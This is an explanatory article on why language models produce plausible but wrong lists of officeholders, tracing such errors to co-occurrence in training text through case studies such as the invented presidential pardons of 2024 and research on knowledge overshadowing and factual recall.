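# How Association in Training Text Produces False Answers in Language Models: The Case of Wrong Lists of Officeholders

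## What goes wrong when a chatbot lists officeholders of a certain kind?

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models and answer a question by continuing the text the user typed. Some of their answers contain plausible falsehoods presented as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Lists of politicians are convenient for studying hallucinations because researchers can check most of the claims against public records.

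*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) includes ChatGPT's answer to the request "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York". The first three names were Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Of these three, only Trump was born in New York City, in the borough of Queens. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston, but both have other strong ties to New York. Clinton represented the state in the US Senate, and Bloomberg was the city's mayor. ChatGPT's list even described Bloomberg as "former Mayor of New York City".

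The same figure, which introduces a method for checking such lists, shows the question "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" with the correct answer, Boston. So a model can have a person's correct birthplace available and still put that person on the wrong list.

### From training text to a name

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The chatbot's software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again until the answer is complete. Suppose an answer has reached "Michael Bloomberg was born in" and the model gives "Boston" a probability of 0.7 and "New" 0.2 (these numbers are invented). Software that always takes the most probable token will print "Boston" every time, while software that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will start on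 "New York", or another name beginning with "New", in about one answer out of five, in both cases without checking a birth record.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes huge collections of documents, which Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as containing billions of tokens of text. At each position, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. If many documents follow "Bloomberg was born in" with "Boston", training raises the probability of "Boston" after those words, without anyone entering the fact individually. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up.

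A simple fact has a subject (Michael Bloomberg), a relation (place of birth) and an object (Boston). Factual recall means producing the object from the subject and the relation. If the relation is "mayor of", the correct object for Bloomberg is New York City. Training text contains both facts, but far more passages mention Bloomberg and New York together for some other reason, such as a budget or a campaign. Two names or terms co-occur when they appear in the same document or passage, whatever relation the text states between them. Co-occurrence can leave an association in the weights, which is a learned tendency of one name or term to raise the probability of another. The association alone does not specify a relation. If the association of "New York" and "politician" with "Bloomberg" has a stronger influence than what the weights hold about his birth, the chatbot wrongly includes him in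 a list of politicians born in New York.

This account fits both wrong names in the ChatGPT answer, but a single output cannot prove it, because it reveals neither the training text nor the model's computation. Dhuliawala and colleagues remark that models fail particularly on facts that occur rarely in training text, and that the false answer is then typically "a similar entity, but an incorrect one". The wrong names in the New York list are similar entities, but rarity looks like a weak competing explanation for them, since Clinton and Bloomberg are among the most written-about politicians in the United States.

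An associated hallucination is a false answer that depends strongly on what the model has learned about the subject of the question. Giving New York as Bloomberg's birthplace would be an example. An unassociated hallucination depends little on the subject. For example, a model that has learned almost nothing about an obscure councillor might output a birthplace that would suit any councillor.

### Four faults in a list

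A list question is one whose correct answer is a set. The reply can be graded on precision, the share of listed names that are correct, and recall, the share of correct names that are listed. One of the three New York names above is correct, so the precision of that fragment is one third. Its recall is close to zero, but that hardly matters, because the user asked only for "some" politicians. Dhuliawala and colleagues built test questions on the same pattern, and the correct set typically held about 600 people, far more than a model will list.

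The Bloomberg error is a wrong inclusion, in which the chatbot lists a real person in a group he doesn't belong to. Association explains this kind of error most directly, because it can produce a name that has every connection to the group except the one in the question.

Leaving out people who belong on a list lowers its recall. The technology writer Gruber (2024) published a transcript from 6 December 2024 in which he asked ChatGPT to list presidential pardons of relatives, friends, administration officials and cronies. The first answer gave three pardons by Trump. When Gruber asked for more, ChatGPT gave thirteen entries for Trump, starting with Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser who plainly met the original request. Association may contribute to such omissions if the model lists the names most strongly linked to the topic first and then stops. A preference for short answers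 or an incomplete source would have the same effect.

A third fault is that a chatbot may invent a person. The think tank Demos tested five AI services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, and its report, as quoted by Local Government Lawyer, lists "'hallucinating' a candidate" among the errors. Association can contribute parts of such an invention, such as a surname common in the region, but it cannot fully explain the error as it does for Bloomberg, because there is no real person for the association to lead to.

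Finally, people may disagree about who counts as a member. Suppose a senator has a Jewish father, a Methodist upbringing and no declared religion. Whether she belongs on a list of Jewish senators depends on whether the list goes by descent, religious practice or self-description, so a list that includes her can look right under one rule and wrong under another. Association may determine whether the model names her, but it doesn't determine which rule is correct. This problem mostly doesn't affect birthplace lists, but it does affect Gruber's list, which included Jimmy Carter's blanket pardon of Vietnam draft evaders. They were neither relatives nor cronies of the president, but Gruber had also written that he was "basically" after controversial pardons, and the entry belongs by that standard.

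### Causes other than association

A chatbot can give a wrong name because its source is false or out of date, rather than because of loose links between words. A model that learns from, or retrieves, a page listing last year's candidates will name those candidates, faithfully reproducing the relation on the page.

Chatbots that search the web can also misread what they find. In early 2026, a study commissioned by The New York Times examined Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. It found many statements that the cited pages did not support, at rates of 37% to 56% depending on the model, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). The study used general questions, so its figures are of limited use for judging answers about politicians in particular, but they show that a citation beside a name is weak evidence that the name is correct.

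The remaining possible explanation is chance. When software draws tokens at random, it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote*, a June 2024 investigation, reports that ChatGPT answered a question about North Carolina's deadline for postal ballots correctly on one computer and one phone but incorrectly on another phone. Random drawing would explain this, but so would different versions of the software on the three devices.

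Asking the same question repeatedly helps to tell these causes apart. If a wrong name appears in many runs and under several wordings, chance is probably not the cause. If the name was correct two years ago, an old source is the first cause to consider. Switching off web search rules out misread pages. News reports about chatbot errors seldom include such tests, so the cause of most published cases remains unknown.

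### The presidential pardons of December 2024

On 1 December 2024, President Joe Biden pardoned his son Hunter (Durkin Richer and Long, 2024). The next day, the television commentator Ana Navarro-Cárdenas answered Biden's critics in a post reproduced in Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024). She wrote that Woodrow Wilson had pardoned his brother-in-law, Hunter deButts, Bill Clinton his brother Roger, and Donald Trump his daughter's father-in-law, Charles Kushner. The Clinton and Trump pardons are real, but there is no evidence that Wilson had a brother-in-law called Hunter deButts. When readers pointed this out, Navarro-Cárdenas posted a screenshot showing that the three pardons came from ChatGPT.

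Two more false claims circulated that week, that George H.W. Bush had pardoned his son Neil and that Jimmy Carter had pardoned his brother Billy. Esquire published the claim about Neil Bush on 3 December and later replaced the article with an editor's note. Esquire's source is unclear, according to The Decoder's *Media personalities stumble as ChatGPT invents presidential pardon history*, so the error may or may not have come from a chatbot. Elizabeth Lopatto, who investigated the affair for The Verge, got both claims from ChatGPT when she asked about presidential pardons.

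KSDK's *No, Jimmy Carter and George H.W. Bush did not pardon family members*, by the fact-checking team VERIFY, uses the US Department of Justice's list of pardons since Richard Nixon to refute the two claims. The article also argues that neither relative could have received a pardon because neither faced criminal charges. But a person can be pardoned without being charged, as Nixon was by Gerald Ford, so the official list is the better proof. That list does not go back to Wilson, however. The Decoder quotes Lopatto as saying that she cannot prove Wilson never pardoned a Hunter deButts, only that such a man was not his brother-in-law. The Decoder had first reported her as claiming that deButts never existed, and had to correct its article.

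Association may have produced the errors about Neil Bush and Billy Carter, though this is conjecture, since nobody in these reports examined the model or its training text. Both men were close relatives of a president and attracted scandal. Libyan officials lent Billy Carter $220,000, and a Senate inquiry followed. Neil Bush paid $50,000 towards the settlement of a federal lawsuit over a failed savings bank. Text about either man therefore mentions a president, a relative and alleged wrongdoing together, much as text about a real family pardon does.

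When Lopatto asked follow-up questions, ChatGPT's output made deButts the husband of Wilson's sister Annie, whose husband was in fact George Howe. In VERIFY's test, he was the husband of Wilson's daughter Margaret, who never married. KSDK also reports that the false pardon of Neil Bush came up again when VERIFY asked about it directly, while the answer about Billy Carter was now correct. The claim about Neil Bush looks more like a learned link because it came up again with a different questioner, while the changing marriages of deButts look more like an unassociated hallucination. His first name may have come from the Hunter in that week's news, but that is a guess based on thin evidence. The tests are also hard to compare because the two reporters worded their questions differently, and by then the false claims were already on the web, where a chatbot with search could have found them.

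Gruber's transcript, from the same week, includes Roger Clinton and Charles Kushner but none of the three false pardons. The difference may be due to chance in sampling, but more likely ChatGPT had searched the web. Its answer opens with the pardon of Hunter Biden, which was then five days old, and in his next message Gruber asks it to rely less on The New York Post as a source.

### Cases and error rates from 2026

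The pardon case involved models from 2024 that are no longer in general use, but newer models have also given wrong names. Before the 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, BBC Wales asked six chatbots for the candidates in the home towns of fictional voters. Summer, in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, reports that Gemini listed people who might "usually" stand in the constituency of Blaenau Gwent Caerffili Rhymni. The list included Hefin David, a former member for the area who had died in 2025, and a Plaid Cymru candidate who was standing in a different constituency.

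These two names resemble Clinton and Bloomberg in New York, because each person had a real connection to the place or the party but not the one the question specified. Yet outdated text explains Hefin David's inclusion at least as well as association does, since he had represented the area. The candidate from another constituency is harder to explain by outdated text, though a misread party list could have produced the same result. The word "usually" suggests that the answer was not based on the actual ballot. Abstention, meaning declining to answer or admitting ignorance, would have served the voter better.

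In a second case, Claude was asked why voters should support Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, and called him a former school superintendent. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, a summary of an article in The Japan Times, attributes the finding to Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, and says that the answer confused Davis with another person, whom the summary does not name. If the two men share a name, that could have led Claude to attribute the other man's career to Davis, but this too is conjecture.

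Several organisations measured how often chatbots err on election questions in 2026, and their results lie far apart.

| Study | Systems | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May 2026 | 4 chatbots | at least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, before the November midterms | 8 chatbots | at least one factual error | nearly 40% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | 7 chatbots | at least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
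| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | 7 chatbots | a clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| States United, January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI | a verifiable factual error | 0% |

Part of the spread comes from the grading. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives Forum AI's figure for May, and the fuller version of that article, The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, adds that Forum AI used its own AI model as the grader. It also puts the error rate of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, at nearly 52%. In the study by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, Claude and Copilot together made three quarters of the clear errors, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic, which makes Claude,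 objected that some of the testing used a programming interface where some safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had compared the two ways of testing and found similar results.

All these rates count errors of every kind, including wrong deadlines and false quotations, so none measures how often association leads a chatbot to list a wrong name. According to UA.News, Forum AI found more errors in answers about voting procedure than in answers about candidates. The totals are therefore an even poorer guide to how common wrong names are.

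The closest measurement of lists comes from States United, a group that works on US elections. In late 2025 its researchers found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's. In early 2026 they found none, in a narrower test that covered three states instead of six. However, ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of cases, compared with 44.4% for Google AI. The percentages for governor are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each is based on a small number of answers. Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates and was still accepting filings, accounts for many of the omissions. Everyone on the lists was a real candidate. States United attributes the omissions to candidate fields that change faster than the systems' training data and periodic web searches can follow.

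## How does text about people turn into links between people and groups?

A news article about New York's budget may name the mayor who proposed it, an opponent who attacked it and a council member who grew up in Queens. A program that counts the articles in which each name appears with "New York" adds one to each person's total. It doesn't record how each person is connected to the city, so it counts the mayor and the council member from Queens the same way.

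Pretraining involves no such counting, but the associations it leaves in the weights can likewise leave out how a person and a group are related. To find out which links a model has learned, researchers often start by counting the training documents that mention both the person and the group, then compare the counts with the model's answers.

### Two measures of co-occurrence

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two terms share a document with how often they would do so by chance. Let p(x) be the share of all documents that mention x, and p(x, y) the share that mention both x and y. Then

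PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

A PMI of 0 bits means that two terms appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, and each additional bit means they appear together twice as often. Jaccard similarity is the number of documents that mention both terms divided by the number that mention at least one of them. It runs from 0 for terms that never appear together to 1 for terms that always do.

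The counts in this example are invented. A collection holds 1,000,000 articles, and 20,000 of them mention New York. It also contains articles about Bloomberg and about a little-known legislator born in the city.

| | Bloomberg | The legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention the person | 2,000 | 40 |
| Articles that mention the person and New York | 1,600 | 20 |
| Shared articles expected by chance | 40 | 0.8 |
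| PMI | log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits | log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits |
| Jaccard similarity | 1,600 / 20,400 ≈ 0.078 | 20 / 20,020 ≈ 0.001 |

Bloomberg scores higher on both measures, although only the legislator was born in New York. The collection may well contain the right answer. It might include two sentences of the form "X was born in New York" about the legislator and none about Bloomberg, but two sentences are very few compared with 1,600 articles.

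Bloomberg's lead in PMI is fragile. If 36 of the legislator's 40 articles mentioned New York, the legislator's PMI would overtake Bloomberg's at about 5.5 bits, but the legislator's Jaccard similarity would stay below 0.002. This is because PMI largely cancels out fame, while Jaccard similarity stays low when almost none of the 20,000 articles about New York mention the legislator. Whether a model's answers appear to follow co-occurrence can therefore depend on which measure the researcher used.

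A model may also link a person to an attribute through a group the person belongs to. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, the cognitive scientist Marcus discusses a biography in which Google's AI Overviews called the American actor Harry Shearer British. He argues that Shearer belongs to groups, such as actors, comedians and musicians, that include many British people, so words for entertainers often appear near the word "British". If he is right, the model could make this error without any text linking Shearer himself to Britain. However, Marcus did not examine the model or its training text, and a direct link would also explain the error, since one of Shearer's best-known roles is the bass player in a fictional English rock band.

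### Wrong answers that share more documents with the subject

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested whether such counts predict a model's errors. They used four open models, three versions of GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J, ranging from 125 million to 6 billion parameters (weights). All four were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text, so Kang and Choi could count in the models' actual training text.

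The researchers took test facts covering 41 relations from LAMA, a standard set of subject-relation-object facts. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Canada is", and checked whether the model ranked the correct object first. For each subject and each possible object, they also counted the documents in the Pile that contained both.

The models did worse when the correct object appeared in a smaller share of the documents about the subject. Some of GPT-J's wrong answers fit the Bloomberg pattern closely. It completed "Tim Mitchell was born in" with London, which appeared with the name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appeared with it in 19. It gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs (5,167 shared documents) instead of Nokia (1,744). A document that mentions Bell Labs and Google because an engineer worked at both would add to the count even if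 it had nothing to do with ownership.

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. This proportion rose for rarer facts, from 15% when the correct answer appeared in an average of 72% of the subject's documents to 95% when the average was about 1%.

Part of that rise would occur even if the model picked at random from the plausible answers, because when the correct answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any other answer will have a higher count. A second result is better evidence of an association. Even for the rarest facts, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared on average in 26% of the subject's documents, so they were mostly words with a substantial link to the subject. But the overall figure of 38% means that most of GPT-J's errors do not fit this pattern, and that co-occurrence with the subject is at best one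 cause among several.

Co-occurrence is often a good guide to the correct answer, which helps explain why a model would learn to depend on it. Kang and Choi tested a rule that used no language model and always chose the object that shared the most documents with the subject. When they allowed only objects that were correct for some fact with the same relation, the rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. The rule fails when the object most strongly linked to the subject is not the correct answer, as when the question is where a mayor was born and the mayor was born outside the city they govern.

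Kang and Choi then tried to correct the models by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Accuracy rose overall, but the models still did worst on facts whose subject and object rarely appeared together in the Pile, even when the fine-tuning examples had included those facts. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, a 2024 conference paper by Zhang, Li and Wu, offers an explanation for this kind of difficulty: models that learn new facts from a limited amount of text tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact itself.

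Kang and Choi also removed up to half of the fine-tuning examples, starting with those whose subject and object appeared together most often. The model then learned more of the rare facts among the remaining examples but fewer of the frequent ones, and it did no better on rare facts it had not seen during fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning a model on a few thousand corrected facts would not remove false links in general, and that each fact probably needs its own correction.

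### Facts that few documents contain

Wrong lists also omit people who belong on them, such as the legislator. The evidence on omissions comes from a much larger count. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, examined 2.1 terabytes of training text with software that recognises people, places and other entities under their different names. For each of thousands of questions from two public collections of quiz and search questions, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

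Accuracy rose strongly with the number of documents that mentioned both entities. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were roughly 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were roughly 10,000. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents about either one. A city's fame therefore does little to help a model answer a question about an obscure native if few texts mention them together.

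Kandpal and colleagues count a document as relevant if it mentions both entities, even if it doesn't state the fact that links them. They read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% held enough information to answer the question, 27% held some useful information, and 40% held none.

Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example.) The estimate assumes that only size changes, so it is a poor forecast for later models, whose developers also changed the training text and methods.

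More text of the same kind may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues found that five text collections, though built by different methods, were similar in which facts they covered well, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* found that pretraining on more data did not significantly improve how well models learned and kept facts. Looking the answer up was more promising. When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to each question, the GPT-Neo models improved on facts of every frequency, and most of all on rare ones.

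Kang and Choi also tested larger models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These were more accurate overall, but they too did worse on facts whose subject and object rarely appeared together in text. OpenAI has not published the training text of these models, so Kang and Choi used counts from the Pile instead. All of these models are now outdated. The 2025 results below show similar links in somewhat newer models, though none of them measures how often current chatbots make such errors.

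### Does co-occurrence cause the errors?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether counts correlate with accuracy simply because questions about rarely mentioned people are harder. They compared the models with human annotators, who could read the relevant Wikipedia text. The annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

In an experiment, they also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web collection called C4. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both entities of any of these questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few.

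This shows that text about a pair of entities helps cause correct answers about the pair. It cannot show that co-occurrence alone has any effect, because the deletion also removed every document that stated the fact. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to delete the sentences about Dante's birth and keep the other texts that mention Dante and Florence, or do the reverse.

Retraining a large model for each such question is expensive. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model’s ‘Factual’ Predictions*, tried to estimate the causes from existing models and their training text. Their example is the unfinished sentence "Barack Obama was born in". They considered three ways in which training text might determine the next word:

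- The model has memorised the sentence and repeats its ending.
- The model gives the place that most often follows "was born in", whoever the subject is.
- The model gives the place that most often appears with Obama, whatever the relation is. They use Chicago as the illustration.

A wrong answer would be an associated hallucination if it came from Obama's name alone, and an unassociated hallucination if it came from the words "was born in" alone.

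The difficulty is that these explanations overlap in real text. A place that often follows "was born in" is also more likely to appear in a complete sentence that the model could have memorised. Elazar and colleagues drew a diagram of which factors influence which others, and used it to decide what to hold constant. The general formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values of z

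Here Y is the model's answer, X is the statistic under study, and Z is anything that might distort the comparison. do(X) means that an experimenter sets X rather than just observing it.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives the correct birthplace for 80% of people from places that often follow "was born in", and for 25% of people from places that rarely do. The training text contains the exact sentence stating the birthplace for 80% of the people from common places and 20% of the people from uncommon ones. Where that sentence exists, the model is right 90% of the time for common places and 85% for uncommon ones. Where it doesn't, the figures are 40% and 10%. If the two groups are equally large, half of all the people have an exact sentence, so the two situations get equal weight. The averages are then 65% for common places and 47.5% for uncommon ones. The estimated effect of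 a common place is therefore 17.5 percentage points, and memorised sentences account for the rest of the original 55-point gap.

With this method, Elazar and colleagues found significant effects for all three explanations in the 32 models they studied. This is the most direct support here for the claim that links between names can override the relation in a question. However, the result depends on a diagram they drew themselves after several rounds of discussion. If the diagram leaves out a factor that influences both the text and the answers, the formula will count that factor's influence as an effect of co-occurrence. The models were also of an older type than today's chatbots, and many fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text.

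### How a frequent fact suppresses a rarer one

Suppose a question asks for the surname of a politician named Donald who became Prime Minister of Poland and later President of the European Council. The answer is Tusk. But in English text, "Trump" follows "Donald" far more often than "Tusk" does, so a model that gives too little weight to the description will answer "Trump". It can make this error even if none of its training documents contains a false statement.

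*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect knowledge overshadowing. In one real example, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" influenced the answer strongly, and "singer" influenced it too little.

Their definition starts with two sets of true statements whose prompts have some words in common. The larger set has m statements, each with a distinguishing part a and the answer Y_a. The smaller set has n statements, each with a distinguishing part b and the answer Y_b. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives the common words together with b and gives Y_a. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues divide one probability by another:

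R = p(Y_a | common words with b) / p(Y_a | common words with a)

R is the rate at which the model wrongly gives the frequent answer, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer correctly. The division keeps a model from getting credit for avoiding an error merely because it never learned the frequent fact. In an invented example, a model that gives the frequent answer 95% of the time when that answer is right and 38% of the time when it is wrong has an R of 0.4.

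Zhang and colleagues found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P = m / n:

R(P) = α × log(P / P_c)

The constants α and P_c come from fitting the line to the data. On this line, each tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same amount to R. To use invented numbers again, if R were 0.2 at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 0.4 at 100 to 1, it would be 0.6 at 1,000 to 1. R cannot keep rising this way, because it cannot go much above 1 for a model that has learned the frequent fact well.

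Two more formulas of the same shape relate R to the size of the model and to what Zhang and colleagues call relative length, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word "singer" is one token out of seven, so the relative length is 7. In the New York example, "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York", the word that should exclude Bloomberg is "born", one of ten, so the relative length counted in words is 10. This kind of list request therefore has two of the features that raise R, a short distinguishing part and a strong imbalance between text about a politician's career and text about his birthplace.

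To test the formulas, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens, which let them control exactly how many statements of each kind a model received. They varied the popularity ratio (from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1), the relative length (from 1 to 100) and the model size (from 160 million to 13 billion parameters), changing one at a time. They then fine-tuned models on invented facts about places, times and other matters, written in ordinary language, to see whether the same relationship held. They also examined Olmo, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public, and again found that more frequent knowledge tended to overshadow less frequent knowledge.

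Most surprisingly, R was higher in larger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more effectively, and that this compression merges a rare statement into the frequent one it resembles. This seems to conflict with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly.

However, the two studies measured different things. Kandpal and colleagues graded models that had read hundreds of gigabytes of real text, in which a rare fact can appear in several wordings and alongside other clues. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on a small body of random tokens that offered no clue except the distinguishing part. They also compared sizes across several families of models, which differ in more than size. For real questions about politicians, the stronger evidence is that larger models make fewer errors overall.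 The artificial data make it plausible that a larger share of the remaining errors comes from overshadowing, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that on lists of real people.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, CoDa, which works as the model produces its answer and needs no further training. It hides parts of the prompt in turn and compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without them. If hiding "singer" barely changes the probabilities, CoDa adjusts them to give the word more influence and make the dominant answer less likely. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 27.9%, 18.3% and 13.1% on three tests in which a familiar answer competes with the correct one.

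### Tracing a wrong name to its trigger

The studies so far describe averages over many questions. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for finding which words of a request produced a particular wrong name. Its opening example is very close to the Bloomberg case. When asked to complete a text about a successful singer born in New York, Olmo named singers who were not born there. Adding a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John, who wrote songs for that film, more probable.

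They explain such errors through subsequences. A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting any number of tokens and keeping the rest in order, so "singer … New York" is a subsequence of "The successful singer was born in New York". They score the link between a subsequence s of the prompt and a piece of output o with

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears) ]

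This has the same form as PMI, with the prompt and the answer in place of two terms in one document. If the subsequences act independently, the log-probability of an output is the sum of its links to all the subsequences in the prompt, plus log P(o), the log of its probability over all prompts. A wrong name is more likely than the correct one when its total is higher.

To simplify the comparison, Sun and colleagues assume that the wrong name and the correct name are about equally common overall. In the invented counts from the beginning of this section, the former mayor's name is far more common than the obscure legislator's. If article counts stand in for the model's probabilities, "New York" gives Bloomberg a lead of 0.7 bits in PMI, and the higher overall frequency of his name adds 5.6 bits. Together they make his name about 80 times as probable as the legislator's. A subsequence that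 contains "born" would have to favour the legislator by more than 6.3 bits to reverse that.

Sun and colleagues also give a reason why the link to "politician … New York" would be stronger in the weights than the link to "born". In a simplified model of training, the amount a subsequence changes the weights depends on how often it occurs multiplied by how wrong the current prediction is. A very rare subsequence therefore barely changes the weights, even when the prediction is badly wrong.

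The tracing method itself proceeds as follows:

1. Pick the wrong part of the answer, for example a name.
2. Produce 512 variants of the prompt by replacing randomly chosen tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "died" or "married".
3. Run the model on the variants and calculate, for each token of the original prompt, how much more often the wrong name appears when that token is present.
4. Keep the 20 best tokens, extend each by one more token from the prompt, score the results and again keep the best 20. Repeat until the subsequence reaches the desired length or the score stops improving.

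Sun and colleagues tested whether the result is a real trigger by placing it in new surroundings. They filled the gaps with random tokens, words chosen by another language model, or whole new sentences, and measured how often the same wrong output came back. They did this for seven kinds of question from a public test of hallucinations, including one about US senators.

When the triggers contained half of the prompt's tokens, they reproduced the wrong output in 46.5% of trials on average on Llama-70B and 42.5% on Olmo-7B. The best of the older methods, which score the importance of single tokens within one prompt, reached 19.8% and 27.5%. On the questions about senators, the new method reached 42.9% on Llama and 30.1% on Olmo, against 11.1% and 13.7% for the best alternative. Results for biographies were weaker, at 29% and 17.3%.

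The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it searches for exactly what the test measures, which is whether the error returns in other contexts. The absolute rates are more informative. Even when the trigger was only a quarter of the prompt and the rest was random tokens, the same false output came back in more than 20% of trials, so the error can hardly be an accident of sampling. But more than half of the trials with the longer triggers did not reproduce the error, so the trigger is often only part of the cause.

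Sun and colleagues also looked for the triggers in Olmo's training text, Dolma, which contains about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens each. For every pair of trigger and wrong output, they calculated the share of documents containing the trigger that also contained the output, and compared it with the rate at which the trigger reproduced the error. The correlation was 0.72, which is strong for such a crude count. A trigger counts as present if its tokens occur in the right order anywhere in a document, so a document this long can match a trigger of common words by accident. The correlation also leaves about half of the variation between triggers unexplained.

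Both parts of this method would be useful for the Bloomberg answer, but outsiders can only do the search for a trigger. It only requires running the model many times, and Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, a commercial model, through OpenAI's API. If the model kept naming Bloomberg when "born" was replaced with "married" or "died", the error would very probably come from his link to New York politics. Finding the texts behind that link would require ChatGPT's training data, which OpenAI keeps private.

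## What happens inside the model when it recalls a name?

Sun and colleagues found the words that trigger a wrong name by changing the prompt and recording the model's output. With an open model, researchers can also record and change the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer. This shows where information about a person enters the computation and whether the relation in the question, such as place of birth, affects the answer.

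### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Today's chatbots run on transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, at that token's position in the text. Every layer then adds something to every vector. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. For position i after layer ℓ, it is

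x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. Attention consists of many small units called heads, each of which computes which earlier positions to draw on and what to take from them. The term m comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works only with what is already at position i. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

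In "Michael Bloomberg was born in", the last position is the word "in". Information that the model computes at Bloomberg's name therefore has to reach "in" through attention before it can help produce "Boston".

### Three steps from a subject to an answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested each model on about 1,200 sentences, chosen because that model completed them correctly.

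Researchers blocked attention to find out when information reaches the last position. Within a window of neighbouring layers, they stopped the last position from receiving anything from the subject's tokens and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They repeated this at every depth in the model, then did the same for the other words, which express the relation. Blocking the subject did the most damage in the middle and upper layers, where it cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the relation words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the most damage in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

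They also examined what builds up at the subject's last token, such as "Music" in "Beats Music". At each layer, they converted the vector there into a score for each token in the vocabulary, as if it were the final vector, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, close to half of these were related to the subject. For the American footballer Joe Montana, they included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". When they set the output of the early MLPs in GPT-2 to zero, the share of related tokens fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

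From these tests they described recall as three steps:

1. In the early layers, mainly the MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads combine the relation with the enriched vector and add one attribute, the answer, to the residual stream at the last position.

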